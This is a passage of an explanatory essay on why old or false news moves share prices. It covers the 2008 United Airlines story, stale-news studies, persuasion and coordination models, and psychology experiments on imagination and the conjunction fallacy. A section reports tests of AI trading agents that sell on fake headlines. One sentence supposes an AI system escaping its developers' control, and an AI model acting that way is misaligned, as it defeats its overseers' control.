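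The slow recovery is harder to defend. To measure it, Carvalho and colleagues estimated where United's shares would have traded without the false story. They first worked out how the shares normally moved with the price of oil, the S&P 500 and an index of world airline shares, using prices at 15-minute intervals from March to 5 September. These three factors explained about 40% of the variation in United's returns. The researchers then calculated the expected path of the shares from the actual movements of all three factors after the false story.

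For the rest of that week the shares traded 19% below this path on average, and 25% below it at worst. They caught up on 16 September, the seventh trading day, and then followed the path closely. If the 19% gap came entirely from fear of bankruptcy, investors still put the chance of bankruptcy at about 21%, up from 2% at the start. They would then in effect have been treating a story that everyone knew to be false as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13.

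United was no less fragile a week later, when the price gap had closed, so a reminder of its fragility doesn't seem to explain the gap. Carvalho and colleagues tested three other explanations. The shares don't seem to have become hard to trade, because the difference between buying and selling prices was nearly normal from the next day and trading volume was above what their model predicted. Investors don't seem to have become unsure what information to trust either, because the shares weren't unusually volatile after the first day. Fears about banks might have held the price down, since United depended on a deal with JPMorgan Chase and this was the week before Lehman Brothers collapsed, but adding financial shares to the model hardly changed the results. In a shorter account, *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (2011), the researchers left the question unanswered. Marshall,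 Visaltanachoti and Cooper (2014), in *Sell the rumour, buy the fact?*, also found the episode puzzling, because they saw no obvious obstacle to buying the cheap shares.

United's rivals fell too. American, Continental, Delta and US Airways were down 26% to 32% at their lowest points that morning and closed down 2.5% to 5.3%. A competitor's bankruptcy can help an airline by removing cheap seats from the market, or be a sign that the whole industry is in trouble. Investors evidently thought the bad sign outweighed the benefit. They had even less reason than United's shareholders to stay worried, but these shares also took about a week to return to their predicted paths. Marshall and colleagues report a quick rebound among other airlines, but Carvalho and colleagues note that this result comes from broad industry indices, which had barely fallen.

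Two hoaxes had similar results. In April 1999 a fake Bloomberg web page announced a takeover of Pairgain Technologies. The shares rose more than 30%, and still closed 10.3% up after the hoax was exposed. In August 2000 a fake press release said that the networking equipment maker Emulex was restating its earnings. Its shares fell more than 58% before trading stopped, and closed 6.5% down despite the correction. In all three cases the correction undid most of the move within hours, but part of the move lasted past the end of the day.

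### Old news in large samples

Economists study EntreMed and United because their share prices moved so much. They rarely write papers about the many times a newspaper repeated old research and the share price didn't move. To learn how old news usually affects prices, researchers need to measure the price change after every article in a large collection, including the unremarkable ones.

Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, measured a story's staleness by how closely its text resembled the previous ten stories about the same firm. Shares moved less on stale stories than on fresh ones, so investors recognise much old news. But shares that moved on a day of stale news tended to move the other way in the following week. These reversals were larger in shares that individual investors traded heavily. Individuals also traded more aggressively on news when it was stale, which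 suggests they were less likely than professionals to know it already.

Investors also seem to make such mistakes with news about the whole economy, even though anyone can look up the unemployment rate for free. Birz (2017), in *Stale Economic News, Media and the Stock Market*, found that newspaper stories about old unemployment figures predicted the S&P 500's return over the next week, and that the effect completely reversed the week after.

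Professionals make mistakes with old news too, especially when an article combines it from several sources. *When Can the Market Identify Old News?* (Fedyk and Hodson, 2019) calls such an article a recombination, and uses "reprint" for an article that mostly repeats a single earlier one. For example, on one day in 2012 a news service reported that the drug company Celgene had agreed to work with a smaller firm, VentiRx, and another reported that Celgene had an option to buy VentiRx. A third article that reported both facts was a recombination. It contained nothing new, but readers could recognise that only if they remembered both earlier articles.

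Fedyk and Hodson recruited 41 people who worked in finance, at firms such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and showed each of them 40 headlines. Half were about one of two invented companies, and the rest were real headlines included as distractions. Participants had ten seconds to rate how new each headline was on a seven-point scale, and the five most accurate won $90. Headlines with new information averaged 4.52, recombinations 3.03 and reprints 2.61, although recombinations and reprints shared the same proportion of words with earlier headlines. About 72% of those who finished rated recombinations as newer than reprints.

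The difference was modest, came from a small experiment, and only just reached statistical significance. Participants also mostly recognized recombinations as old, rating them much less new than real news. The evidence from prices is more persuasive because it draws on over 17 million articles on the Bloomberg terminal between 2000 and 2014. Fedyk and Hodson classed an article as old if at least 60% of its distinct words had appeared in the five most similar articles about the same firm from the previous three days. About 70% of articles were old by this definition, and roughly a quarter of those were recombinations.

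Prices moved more on recombinations than on reprints. If 10% of a firm's stories on a given day were recombinations instead of reprints, its share price moved an extra 0.13%, up or down, on the next trading day. The extra movement was more likely to reverse over the following week. Investors reacted less to old news over the years, but the gap between their reactions to recombinations and reprints grew. *When can the market identify old news?* (2023), the published version of the paper, adds that the effect holds for news of differing tone and ambiguity.

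An article that recombines old news can deserve a price reaction if two facts together imply something that neither implies alone. But a price move based on such an insight should last, and these moves tended not to. An essay like Citrini's recombines old facts on a much larger scale and connects them with a chain of causes. Fedyk and Hodson's result gives some reason to expect investors to overestimate how new such an essay is, though the articles they studied mostly put facts side by side without drawing conclusions.

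### Numbers and stories

Investors can also react too little to real news, so a study of overreaction has to compare different kinds of news. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 US shares, nearly all from 2024 to 2026. A language model sorted the articles into 17 kinds, such as earnings reports and product launches, and grouped those that covered the same story. About 55% of the articles were follow-ups to a story already reported.

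The researchers measured each share's abnormal return around the news, which is the difference between its actual return and the return that the market's movement predicted. On average, shares rose before good news and on the day of publication, then fell behind this benchmark over the following weeks. The later lag wasn't a sign of widespread overreaction, because the benchmark didn't fit the period. Neutral articles give investors no reason to push a price up or down, yet over the month after neutral coverage, small companies fell 0.92% behind the benchmark and large companies fell 0.34% behind. Companies with no news at all also fell behind, so publicity wasn't the cause.

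A share that falls by 0.9% after good news appears to be giving back a gain. A share that falls by the same amount after bad news appears to be still absorbing the blow. In both cases the cause may be the same general decline. The researchers therefore used neutral news as a placebo:

adjusted drift = direction of the news × (abnormal return − average abnormal return after neutral news at companies of similar size)

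The direction is +1 for good news and −1 for bad. With this correction, the average drift after both good and bad news was almost exactly zero, leaving only differences between kinds of news. The table shows some of these differences in percent, where a plus sign means a move in the direction of the news. Only the last column includes the correction.

| Kind of news | Move over the six days up to publication | Adjusted drift, 6 to 20 days later |
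|---|---|---|
| Dividends and buybacks | +0.22 | +0.35 |
| Earnings | +1.41 | +0.22 |
| Company forecasts | +1.43 | +0.13 |
| Analysts' ratings | +1.12 | +0.10 |
| Competition | +0.90 | −0.17 |
| Leadership | +0.28 | −0.18 |
| Product launches | −0.03 | −0.18 |
| The wider economy, told through one company | +0.04 | −0.34 |

The paper concludes that markets "underreact to numbers and overreact to stories". The claim about numbers is better supported, because economists have long known that share prices keep drifting after earnings reports. Among the results for stories, only the one for stories about the wider economy clearly holds after a correction for testing 17 kinds of news at once. The result for launches disappears if the researchers compare launches only with neutral articles about launches.

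It is also unclear what earlier move the shares were reversing. Before and during publication of the stories about the wider economy, shares had moved only 0.04% in the direction of the news, and they later drifted 0.34% the other way. Correcting the first figure for the general decline would probably raise it by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, which would still leave it smaller than the later drift. Journalists may write cheerful articles of this kind about companies whose shares are already too expensive. Kargarzadeh and colleagues say they are describing when prices moved, not claiming that the news caused the moves. Articles often report price moves that have already happened. When the researchers kept only the first report of each story, the rise before earnings news shrank from 1.41% to 1.02%.

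Most of the researchers work for companies that sell AI-based financial products. The articles come from NewsWitch, a commercial news product made by Zanista AI, where two of the researchers work, and the paper tells readers how to get access to it. These ties are a reason for caution about the choice of data and categories. But some of the results go against the interests of anyone who sells news-based trading. Betting against small companies with launch and partnership news earned 15.8% a year before costs, while betting against every small company with any news earned 15.9%.

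A separate study found a similar pattern over a much longer period. Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, used 6.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022. They first removed whatever they could have predicted from data about the company, then checked whether prices continued or reversed after news on each topic. Investors underreacted to news full of numbers, and overreacted to ambiguous news and to topics that were getting a lot of attention. (Kelly also works for AQR, an investment firm.)

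But Didisheim and colleagues also found that investors underreact to bad news, whereas Kargarzadeh and colleagues found no difference between good and bad news after applying their placebo. Stories about AI disasters are ambiguous and attract attention, but they are also bad news. Didisheim and colleagues' longer study suggests that the ambiguity and attention would make investors overreact, while the bad news would make them underreact. Neither study shows which effect would be stronger.

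### When a reaction to old news is reasonable

A price move after a prominent article can correct a price that was wrong. *Front-Page News* (Fedyk, 2023) compares stories on the front page of Bloomberg's terminal with equally important stories placed elsewhere. The front-page stories had 240% more trading and 176% larger price moves in the first ten minutes. Prices fully reflected the front-page stories within an hour, and the response to the other stories eventually converged to the same level. So the front page mainly made prices adjust sooner. If investors overlooked EntreMed's results in November, their later reaction could have corrected a price that was too low.

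This argument justifies EntreMed's lasting share price of $30 better than its temporary price of $52. It also has to explain why the shares rose in November and then lost the gain. Some investors had clearly noticed the results, but the market then valued the company no more highly than before.

Attention can also make a drug company more valuable, even if people learn nothing new about its drugs. If attention raises its share price, a small firm can fund clinical trials by selling fewer new shares, and being well known may help it attract partners and staff.

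Publicity can also make shares easier to trade. Investors are wary of buying from someone who may know more than they do. In *Does Public Financial News Resolve Asymmetric Information?* (2010), Tetlock argues that public news narrows the gap between what investors know, which makes them more willing to take the other side of a trade. An article could have this effect even if specialists already knew its contents, because it informs everyone else. Easier trading could justify a somewhat higher price, but hardly a fourfold increase.

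Later events can also give old information more meaning, as happened with DeepSeek's cost figure when its next model turned out so well. Investors often can't tell whether a price already reflects what they have just learned. Peress and Schmidt (2024), in *Uncertainty about what is in the price*, model traders who judge this from recent price movements. If the price has barely moved, they infer that their information is probably new. This rule is sensible, but traders who follow it will sometimes trade on stale news by mistake.

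Old news typically moves share prices far less than it did in the famous cases. EntreMed rose 330% in a day, but in the large samples the differences between kinds of news are mostly a few tenths of a percent. Those are averages over millions of articles, nearly all of them far less exciting than a possible cure for cancer, so we can't infer from them how much a rare viral story moves a price. But if all we know is that an old story has reached the front page, we should expect the price to move very little.

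### AI trading agents

AI agents now read news and trade on it, and they could in principle remember every earlier article about a company. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (Harris, 2026) tested how well 14 agents judged news in July 2026. Professional analysts invented 82 plausible events at companies that make or depend on computer chips, and a language model wrote them up as articles. Each agent received an invented article with five real recent ones and two old company documents. The agent could search the web and had to judge whether each item was new, how important it was, and whether it was good or bad for the company.

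The best agent agreed with the analysts on all three questions in 52.4% of cases. The best score on newness alone was 80.5%, but an agent that always answered "new" would have scored 78%, because the analysts had labelled 64 of the 82 events as new. The agents weren't doing that, and two of them gave fully correct answers on 15 of the 18 old stories but on only 28% and 36% of the new ones. Harris accepts that other professionals could reasonably have chosen different labels, so even a very good human analyst might not score 100%.

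The most instructive failure was the opposite of the one Fedyk and Hodson found in people. A chip company had told investors to expect a profit margin of "around 20%". In the invented article, the company said "up to 20%". The expected margin had become the maximum, which the analysts considered important bad news. Eleven of the 14 agents said the article contained nothing new. A measure of staleness based on shared words would also have classed the article as old news.

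The agents also differed in how often they raised apparent false alarms, flagging between about 1% and 32% of the surrounding articles and documents as new and important. Nearly all of these alarms were about recent articles, so the agents could recognize an old company report as old but had trouble with new articles that repeated familiar facts. No analyst had checked each surrounding item, so some of the alarms may have been correct.

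*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested how three language models respond to reports that may be false. Each model held some shares and had to buy, sell or hold. After an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company, one model sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time, almost always their whole holding. All three sold every time they saw a version of the fake Emulex press release. With two more recent hoaxes, one model nearly always held its shares and usually wrote that the report needed confirmation, while the other two nearly always sold.

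One of those two models seemed more careful when given a famous 2013 hoax in its original wording. It sold in only 28% of cases, and in most other cases pointed out that the report was a known hoax. When the researchers changed one name, it sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently memorized the hoax without learning to question similar reports. Newer models may do better on both tests, but a good score on old hoaxes won't show that they can spot a new one.

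In a simulated market, Wang and Saxena found that the false headline did no damage if agents had to confirm it with a second source before trading. They note that this protection weakens when the second outlet has copied the first, as happened with United. By 11:03 on the morning of the plunge, a trader could have found the bankruptcy story on both a newspaper's website and Bloomberg. The 97-cent share price in the article would have been a more useful check.

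## Models of how a story without new facts can move beliefs and prices

Price records show that old information can move share prices, but not what the people who traded on it were thinking. Economists have built formal models of several explanations. A reader may reinterpret facts they already knew, or learn of a possibility they had never considered. A trader may think a story is worthless but sell anyway because they expect other people to believe it. A story may also keep spreading while the traders who know better can't afford to bet against it. Only some of these people are making a mistake, so the same fall in prices could result from foolish or sensible trading.

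### A new reading of known facts

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who can't change the facts but can choose how to explain them. A model, in their sense, is a rule for how probable the known data would be in each possible state of the world. The reader starts with a default model, which is the explanation they would have used anyway, and switches to the persuader's if:

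probability of the data under the new model ≥ probability of the data under the default model

After switching, the reader applies Bayes' rule correctly, but within the new model.

In their main example, an entrepreneur has founded five startups. The first two failed and the last three succeeded, and an investor wants to know the chance that the sixth will succeed. Before seeing any results, the investor considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Under the default model, which is true in this example, the same rate applied to all five startups, and the sixth has a 57% chance. A persuader then argues that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. If the investor accepts this, the estimate rises to 80%.

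Under the default model, this exact run of results had a probability of 1 in 60, or 1.7%. Under the persuader's model, two failures in a row had a probability of 1/3 and three successes in a row 1/4, so the full run had a probability of 1 in 12, or 8.3%. The false story makes the data five times as probable, so the investor adopts it.

A likelihood ratio of 5 would be respectable evidence if the persuader had named the turning point in advance. But the persuader chose it from four possible places after seeing the results. If an investor starts with a 50% chance that there was no turning point and divides the rest equally among the four places, averaging over all five models gives the next startup a 70% chance of success. An investor who starts out 90% sure that nothing changed should put that chance at 61%. The story therefore deserves some weight, but an investor who jumps to 80% isn't allowing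 for the other turning points the persuader could have chosen.

The need to fit the data also limits how far a persuader can move someone. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that, even with a completely free choice of model:

highest belief the persuader can produce = prior belief ÷ probability of the data under the default model

Suppose a client thinks that 20% of mutual funds are good, and that last year a good fund had a 75% chance of high returns and a bad fund had a 25% chance. The overall chance of high returns was then 35%. A broker can raise the client's belief that a fund with high returns is good to at most 57% (20 ÷ 35), because the client rejects any story that explains last year's returns worse than the client's own model does. If the broker claims that only good funds ever have high returns, the overall chance of high returns would be at most 20%, so the client rejects the claim.

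The same formula limits how far a scenario can move a reader who gives an AI-driven crisis a 5% chance. If recent events had a 50% probability under the reader's own view of the economy, a scenario can raise the 5% to 10% at most. If recent events were more surprising, with a 25% probability, the limit is 20%. Stories should therefore persuade best just after something puzzling has happened, and Citrini published its essay in the middle of a sell-off. The economy also produces a great deal of ambiguous data, and the limit gets weaker as people have more of it to explain, because any realistic model gives a long and messy record a low probability.

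Persuasion can leave a reader better off. A patient who can't interpret a test result, for example, usually does better with a doctor's interpretation. In the model, readers are harmed because they ignore both the persuader's motives and the persuader's freedom to pick a story once the facts are known.

Open debate does not necessarily help either. When several persuaders compete, each needs a story that fits the past better than rival stories do, and the best-fitting story is one in which everything that happened was to be expected. Expected data give nobody a reason to change their mind, so readers of such a debate may stay close to their prior beliefs even when the data should have moved them.

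### An experiment with invented companies

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested these ideas with 720 people recruited online, half as investors and half as advisers. Each pair saw ten years of successes and failures at an invented company, which had changed its chief executive at some unknown point. The adviser sent the investor a story made up of three numbers: the year of the change, and the chance of success before and after it. The investor then estimated the company's chance of success under the current chief executive, and earned more for accuracy. One third of advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was accurate, one third if it was high, and one third if it was low. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

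In one version, investors knew that advisers had exactly the same data as they did, but the advisers' stories still moved investors' estimates in the direction the advisers wanted. Advisers who wanted a high estimate praised the new chief executive and, to keep the story consistent with the data, criticised the old one.

Investors in another version had to choose between the true account, which came from a computer, and a human adviser's story. They chose the human's story 49% of the time, though not all of these choices were bad, because a third of the human advisers were trying to help. In later rounds, the computer always gave the true chance of success under the current chief executive, but the researchers varied how well its account of the past fitted the data. A good fit alone made investors 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story, a clear but not huge effect.

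Barron and Fries also tried to protect investors by telling them what their adviser stood to gain, or by asking them to interpret the data themselves before hearing the story. Neither brought the average investor closer to the truth. Professional investors with more money at stake might do better. Still, the story consisted of only three numbers, so a scenario doesn't need to be vivid to mislead people.

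### A possibility the reader had not counted

In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules some possibilities out and the remaining ones share their probability. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model the opposite case, in which someone discovers a possibility that was missing from their list. Under their axioms, the new possibility takes probability from all the old ones in proportion. If δ is the probability of the new possibility, then, in the notation of Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*:

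new probability of an old possibility = (1 − δ) × its former probability

Suppose a reader gives continued growth a probability of 80%, an ordinary recession 15% and a banking crisis 5%. The reader then sees an essay describing an AI-driven slump they had never thought of, and gives it 10%. The other three fall to 72%, 13.5% and 4.5%. Growth is still 16 times as likely as a banking crisis, as it should be, because the reader has learned nothing about how those two compare.

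*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the rule's strength and weakness with an urn of 50 black and 50 white marbles, to which someone adds an unknown number of red ones. The rule requires black and white to remain equally likely, however many red marbles there are. But it doesn't determine the chance of drawing red, which is about 1% with one red marble and 50% with a hundred.

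A reader who had truly overlooked the AI slump is therefore right to change their beliefs even without a new fact, but the theory doesn't determine whether they should give it a probability of 1% or 50%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where prior probabilities come from either. That seems logically correct, but in practice people can write down a prior before they see the evidence, and others can hold them to it. They can only choose δ after hearing the story, when its author has already had a chance to influence the number. Chakravarty and colleagues add an assumption that settles all the other probabilities, but they also assume that whoever discovers the new possibility learns δ along with it, which isn't true of readers of an AI scenario.

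The reader has to get δ from somewhere else, for example by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in the story. The earlier reader who found a 3% path to very high unemployment and added it to an existing 5% did this. Strictly, the old 5% should first shrink to 4.85%, for a total of 7.85% instead of 8%.

People seem to follow the rule fairly well. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, participants watched 20 draws from an urn that held two prizes. On average they gave no probability to any other prize. The experimenters then produced a hidden second urn and tipped its contents into the first. Participants gave the new prize some probability without systematically changing the ratio between the probabilities of the old ones. Those who had been warned about possible new prizes valued a draw from the urn more highly than those who hadn't, so awareness of the unknown didn't make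 them pessimistic.

But in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) found that participants eventually gave up their old view altogether when the rules of the old world might themselves have changed. Many AI scenarios are about this kind of change. Citrini argued that the forces that normally end a recession would stop working. A reader who accepts that has good reason to revise the odds of ordinary recessions too, so reverse Bayesianism no longer fixes even the ratios between the reader's old probabilities.

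### Selling on a story one doesn't believe

A trader who plans to sell next week cares less about what a share is worth than about what other people will pay for it. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model people who want to be right but also want to be close to everyone else. Each person sees a public signal *y* about the true value, which everyone sees, and a private signal *x*, which nobody else sees. Both contain random errors. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and is written α for the public signal and β for the private one. The person's best choice of action is:

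action = (1 − r) × expected true value + r × expected average action of others

The coordination weight *r* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much it matters to be close to others. When *r* is zero, the person weights each signal in proportion to its precision, so the public signal gets a weight of α ÷ (α + β). If the signals are equally precise, this weight is 1/2.

To find the weight when *r* is above zero, suppose that everyone puts a weight *k* on their private signal and 1 − *k* on the public one. Errors in private signals cancel out across a large population, so each person expects the average action to be *k* times the expected true value plus (1 − *k*) times *y*. Putting this into the equation for the best action gives a weight on one's own private signal of:

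(1 − r + rk) × β ÷ (α + β)

Since everyone is in the same position, this must equal *k*. Solving for *k* and subtracting it from 1 gives the weight on the public signal:

weight on the public signal = α ÷ (α + β(1 − r))

With equal precision and a coordination weight of one half, it is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 2/3.

The rise from 1/2 to 2/3 comes from people reasoning about each other. Someone who expects others to give the public signal a weight of 50% should give it 62.5%, because it helps to predict what they will do. Someone who expects others to have worked that out should give it 65.6%, and further rounds bring the figure closer to 66.7%. Real people tend to stop early. *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015) reports that, in experiments with equally precise signals, the weight on the public signal rose with the importance of coordination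 but mostly stayed at or below the level that corresponds to 62.5% in this example.

The effect can be much larger for a poor signal that everybody sees. If an essay is one tenth as precise as traders' own research, traders should give it a weight of about 9%. With a coordination weight of 0.9, which might be realistic for traders who hold shares for only a few days, they give it 50%.

A trader can also sell without believing the essay. Suppose the trader is sure a share is worth $100 but expects others to act as if it were worth $94. With a coordination weight of one half, the trader will act as if it were worth $97 and sell at any price above that. The others may not believe the essay either, as long as they expect somebody to. Familiar facts can move prices in the same way when they appear on a front page, as EntreMed's did, because each reader then knows that all the others have seen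 them.

However, if everyone knows that a signal is pure noise, α is zero and so is the signal's weight, whatever the value of *r*. In what economists call sunspot models, a meaningless signal can still move a market if everyone expects it to.

The price in Morris and Shin's model can be wrong even though no individual trader makes a mistake. If the public signal is 10% too low and the private signals are right on average, the average action is 6.7% too low. It would be only 5% too low if traders weighted the signals by their precision alone. Publishing information can then do more harm than good. The economist Lars Svensson objected that this requires private information to be more precise than public information, which is unrealistic for a central bank's forecasts. The objection is weaker for a viral essay, which may well be less accurate than a professional investor's own research.

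### How stories spread, and why informed traders may let them

The economist Robert Shiller, in the 2017 lecture *Narrative Economics*, suggested modeling the spread of economic stories like that of infectious diseases. In the simplest epidemic model, people catch a story from those telling it, and tellers gradually lose interest and stop. The story's reach depends on how many people each teller would pass it to before stopping if nobody had heard it yet. If that number is 0.9, the story soon dies out. At 1.5 it eventually reaches 58% of the population, and at 3 it reaches 94%. A slightly catchier story can therefore reach far more people, and the model has no term for whether the story is true.

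Shiller showed that mentions of some economic ideas, such as the Laffer curve (the claim that cutting high tax rates can raise revenue), rose and fell much like cases in an epidemic. It is harder to show that the stories changed what people did. Barron and Fries cite Shiller's example of US Senator Arthur Capper, who in 1920 blamed rising prices on "profiteers" and urged people to boycott overpriced goods. This may have contributed to the recession that followed. But people talk more about the economy when it is already in trouble, so a story can spread as a slump deepens even if the story has no effect.

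The epidemic model describes who hears a story, but not how much each listener should believe it. A listener who counts every retelling as new evidence is making a mistake. Rival interpretations also spread. In a later paper on social networks, Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people adopt whichever interpretation in their network best explains the data. In many kinds of network, this leaves beliefs closer to where they started than they would be if people had never talked. So whether the spread of a scenario makes investors more excitable may depend on whether good rebuttals spread with it.

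When frightened readers sell shares too cheaply, informed traders could profit by buying them, but Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in 1997 why these traders may not correct the mistake at once. Most of them invest other people's money, and often borrow more. For example, a fund might spend $10 million from clients and $20 million from lenders on shares that are worth $100 each but sell for $94. If the price recovers to $100, the fund makes about $1.9 million. If it first falls to $80, the fund loses about $4.5 million, nearly half its clients' money. Lenders may then demand repayment and clients may leave, which forces the fund to sell when the shares are cheapest. Managers who foresee this will make a smaller bet, or none. Betting against an overpriced share is riskier still, because the trader must borrow the share to sell it and its price can rise without limit.

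These limits are especially tight for a story about the whole economy. A trader who thinks that readers of a scenario have undervalued DoorDash can buy its shares and bet against a similar company, which cancels out the effect of most other news. There is nothing similar to bet against for the whole market. If an essay has pushed the S&P 500 1% too low, and the index typically moves 1% a day, it will typically move about 4.6% over a month for other reasons. Few traders would take that risk for an expected gain of 1%, so a small error in the index could last for weeks even if every professional had spotted it.

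### Telling the explanations apart

The models make different predictions, but no single measurement distinguishes all of them. The table shows what we would expect to see after a frightening story if each model were the main explanation.

| Explanation | Reversal | Trading volume | Beliefs in surveys | Long-dated assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reading of known facts | When new data or a better story arrives | High if readers started with different views | Estimates of the danger rise, and explanations of past events change | Fall |
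| New possibility | None on average, if readers judge its size well | High only if readers disagree about its size | Estimates rise most among people who had not thought of it | Fall, and stay down |
| Beliefs about others | Soon, as attention passes | Low, because traders lean the same way | People's own estimates barely change, but their guesses about others do | Barely move |
| Spread with limited arbitrage | Slow, especially where betting against the story is costly | Rises and falls with retellings | Estimates rise in each group as the story reaches it | Fall if those who believe it trade them |

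Price reversal is the easiest of these to measure, but it does little to distinguish the four explanations. Three predict it, and the fourth allows it if readers first give a new possibility too much weight. Trading volume is even weaker evidence because it rises after almost any news, though prices can move with little trading when everyone changes their mind in the same way.

A survey could do better by asking the same people, before and after a story spreads, how likely a given crisis is and how likely the average investor would say it is. If only the second answer changes, people are trading on how they expect each other to react. To have earlier answers to compare, researchers would need to run the survey regularly and wait for a story to go viral.

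When a scenario has dates, option prices can help a researcher tell whether investors believed it or only feared that other readers would panic. An investor can buy options that insure against a large fall in the S&P 500 before a given day. In the Citrini essay, the market doesn't crash until November 2027. Investors who believed the essay should have bid up insurance lasting until mid-2028 much more than insurance expiring in March 2026. Those who feared only that other readers would panic should have bid up the March 2026 insurance more. The prices of long-dated options are imperfect evidence, since few people trade them and a buyer can resell them before they expire. These prices also rise when investors become more averse to risk in general, so a researcher would want to compare them with the survey answers.

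## Experiments on imagining, detail and story form

Barron and Fries' advisers misled investors without vivid writing, but people who worry about AI scenarios usually worry about concrete details such as the invented headlines and the product manager driving for Uber. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people find an event more likely after they picture it, hear more details about it or read about it as a story. They assign people at random to different versions, so tariffs or other news can't explain the results. Most participants, though, have been students or paid online volunteers with little at stake.

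### Picturing an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory was more likely than the other students did. The students learned nothing about either candidate from the exercise, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and the two groups should have given about the same answer.

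In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season. But the effect didn't appear in their predictions of the team's record. Perhaps the question about the record made them think about opponents and past results instead of the season they had pictured. With so few students, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

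Some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, which made no difference. Carroll concluded that people were using the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. This often works, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when an event comes to mind easily only because someone has just asked us to picture it.

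Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested, came to think that event was more likely to happen to them. They also found that imagining can change behaviour. They visited homeowners and described the advantages of cable television to some, while asking others to imagine enjoying it themselves. About 47% of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the rest. Picturing an evening in front of the television may be a sensible way to find out whether you would like it, so this difference doesn't show that they misjudged a probability.

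Imagining can also make an event seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985, reprinted 2012), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Some were told of symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others of symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who tried to imagine catching it thought they were more likely to get it when the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely when they were hard to picture.

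A reader who can't picture how an AI system would escape its developers' control may mistake that difficulty for a sign that it won't happen. Most people also can't picture how a bank run spreads through the market for overnight loans, but that has happened.

### Adding detail

People can judge a detailed claim more probable than a plainer claim it contains. In the best-known demonstration, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 undergraduates about Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

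Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well each description matched Linda rather than how likely it was to be true. They found similar errors in professional forecasters' judgments of world events. A detail could likewise make a scenario fit a reader's expectations better while making it less likely to come true.

Critics replied that the students may have reasoned well about a badly worded question, because next to "bank teller and feminist", the plain "bank teller" can seem to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman showed some people only the detailed claim and others only the plain one, each among other claims to rank from most to least likely. The detailed claim ranked 3.3 out of five on average and the plain one 4.4 (quoted in Collins, *Debating the conjunction fallacy*). People still found the detailed claim more likely when they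 had no reason to read "not a feminist" into the plain one.

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig raised a different objection, that "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone who is either, as "friends and family" does. In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman ran experiments together to settle their disagreement, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, but the results were mixed. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people, asking each participant how many out of 100 people like Linda fit one description. It also asked about James, a rebellious dropout from a family of artists. The clumsy phrase "and are" makes clear that both halves must be true of the same person. The table shows the average answers.

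| Description | Linda | James |
|---|---|---|
| The likely half alone (feminists; artists) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| The unlikely half alone (bank tellers; Republicans) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

If people who took "and" to mean "either" answered about 60 and everyone else answered about 10, fewer than one in five people misreading the question would have been enough to produce the average of 18.8 for Linda. But if Hertwig's objection explained the whole effect, the clearer wording should have brought the average down to about 10, and it didn't. The question also asked for a count, so nobody could have taken "probable" to mean "plausible", another common objection.

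The James case is a problem for Tversky and Kahneman's explanation. His description fits a Republican artist better than it fits a Republican, yet people thought Republican artists were slightly rarer than Republicans, as logic requires. Adding detail evidently doesn't always make a claim seem more likely, and Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on context.

People also make this error less often when they have a reason to be careful. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, the economists Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin offered small payments for the right answer and found significantly fewer errors than Tversky and Kahneman had. Errors fell much further when people could discuss the question, especially in groups of three. Professional investors have money at stake and colleagues to consult, so they should be less likely to make this mistake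 than someone reading a scenario alone.

### Listing the ways something could happen

A scenario often takes a broad outcome, such as a recession, and describes particular ways it could come about. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which says that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description brings to mind some amount of evidence, called its support and written *s*, and:

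judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

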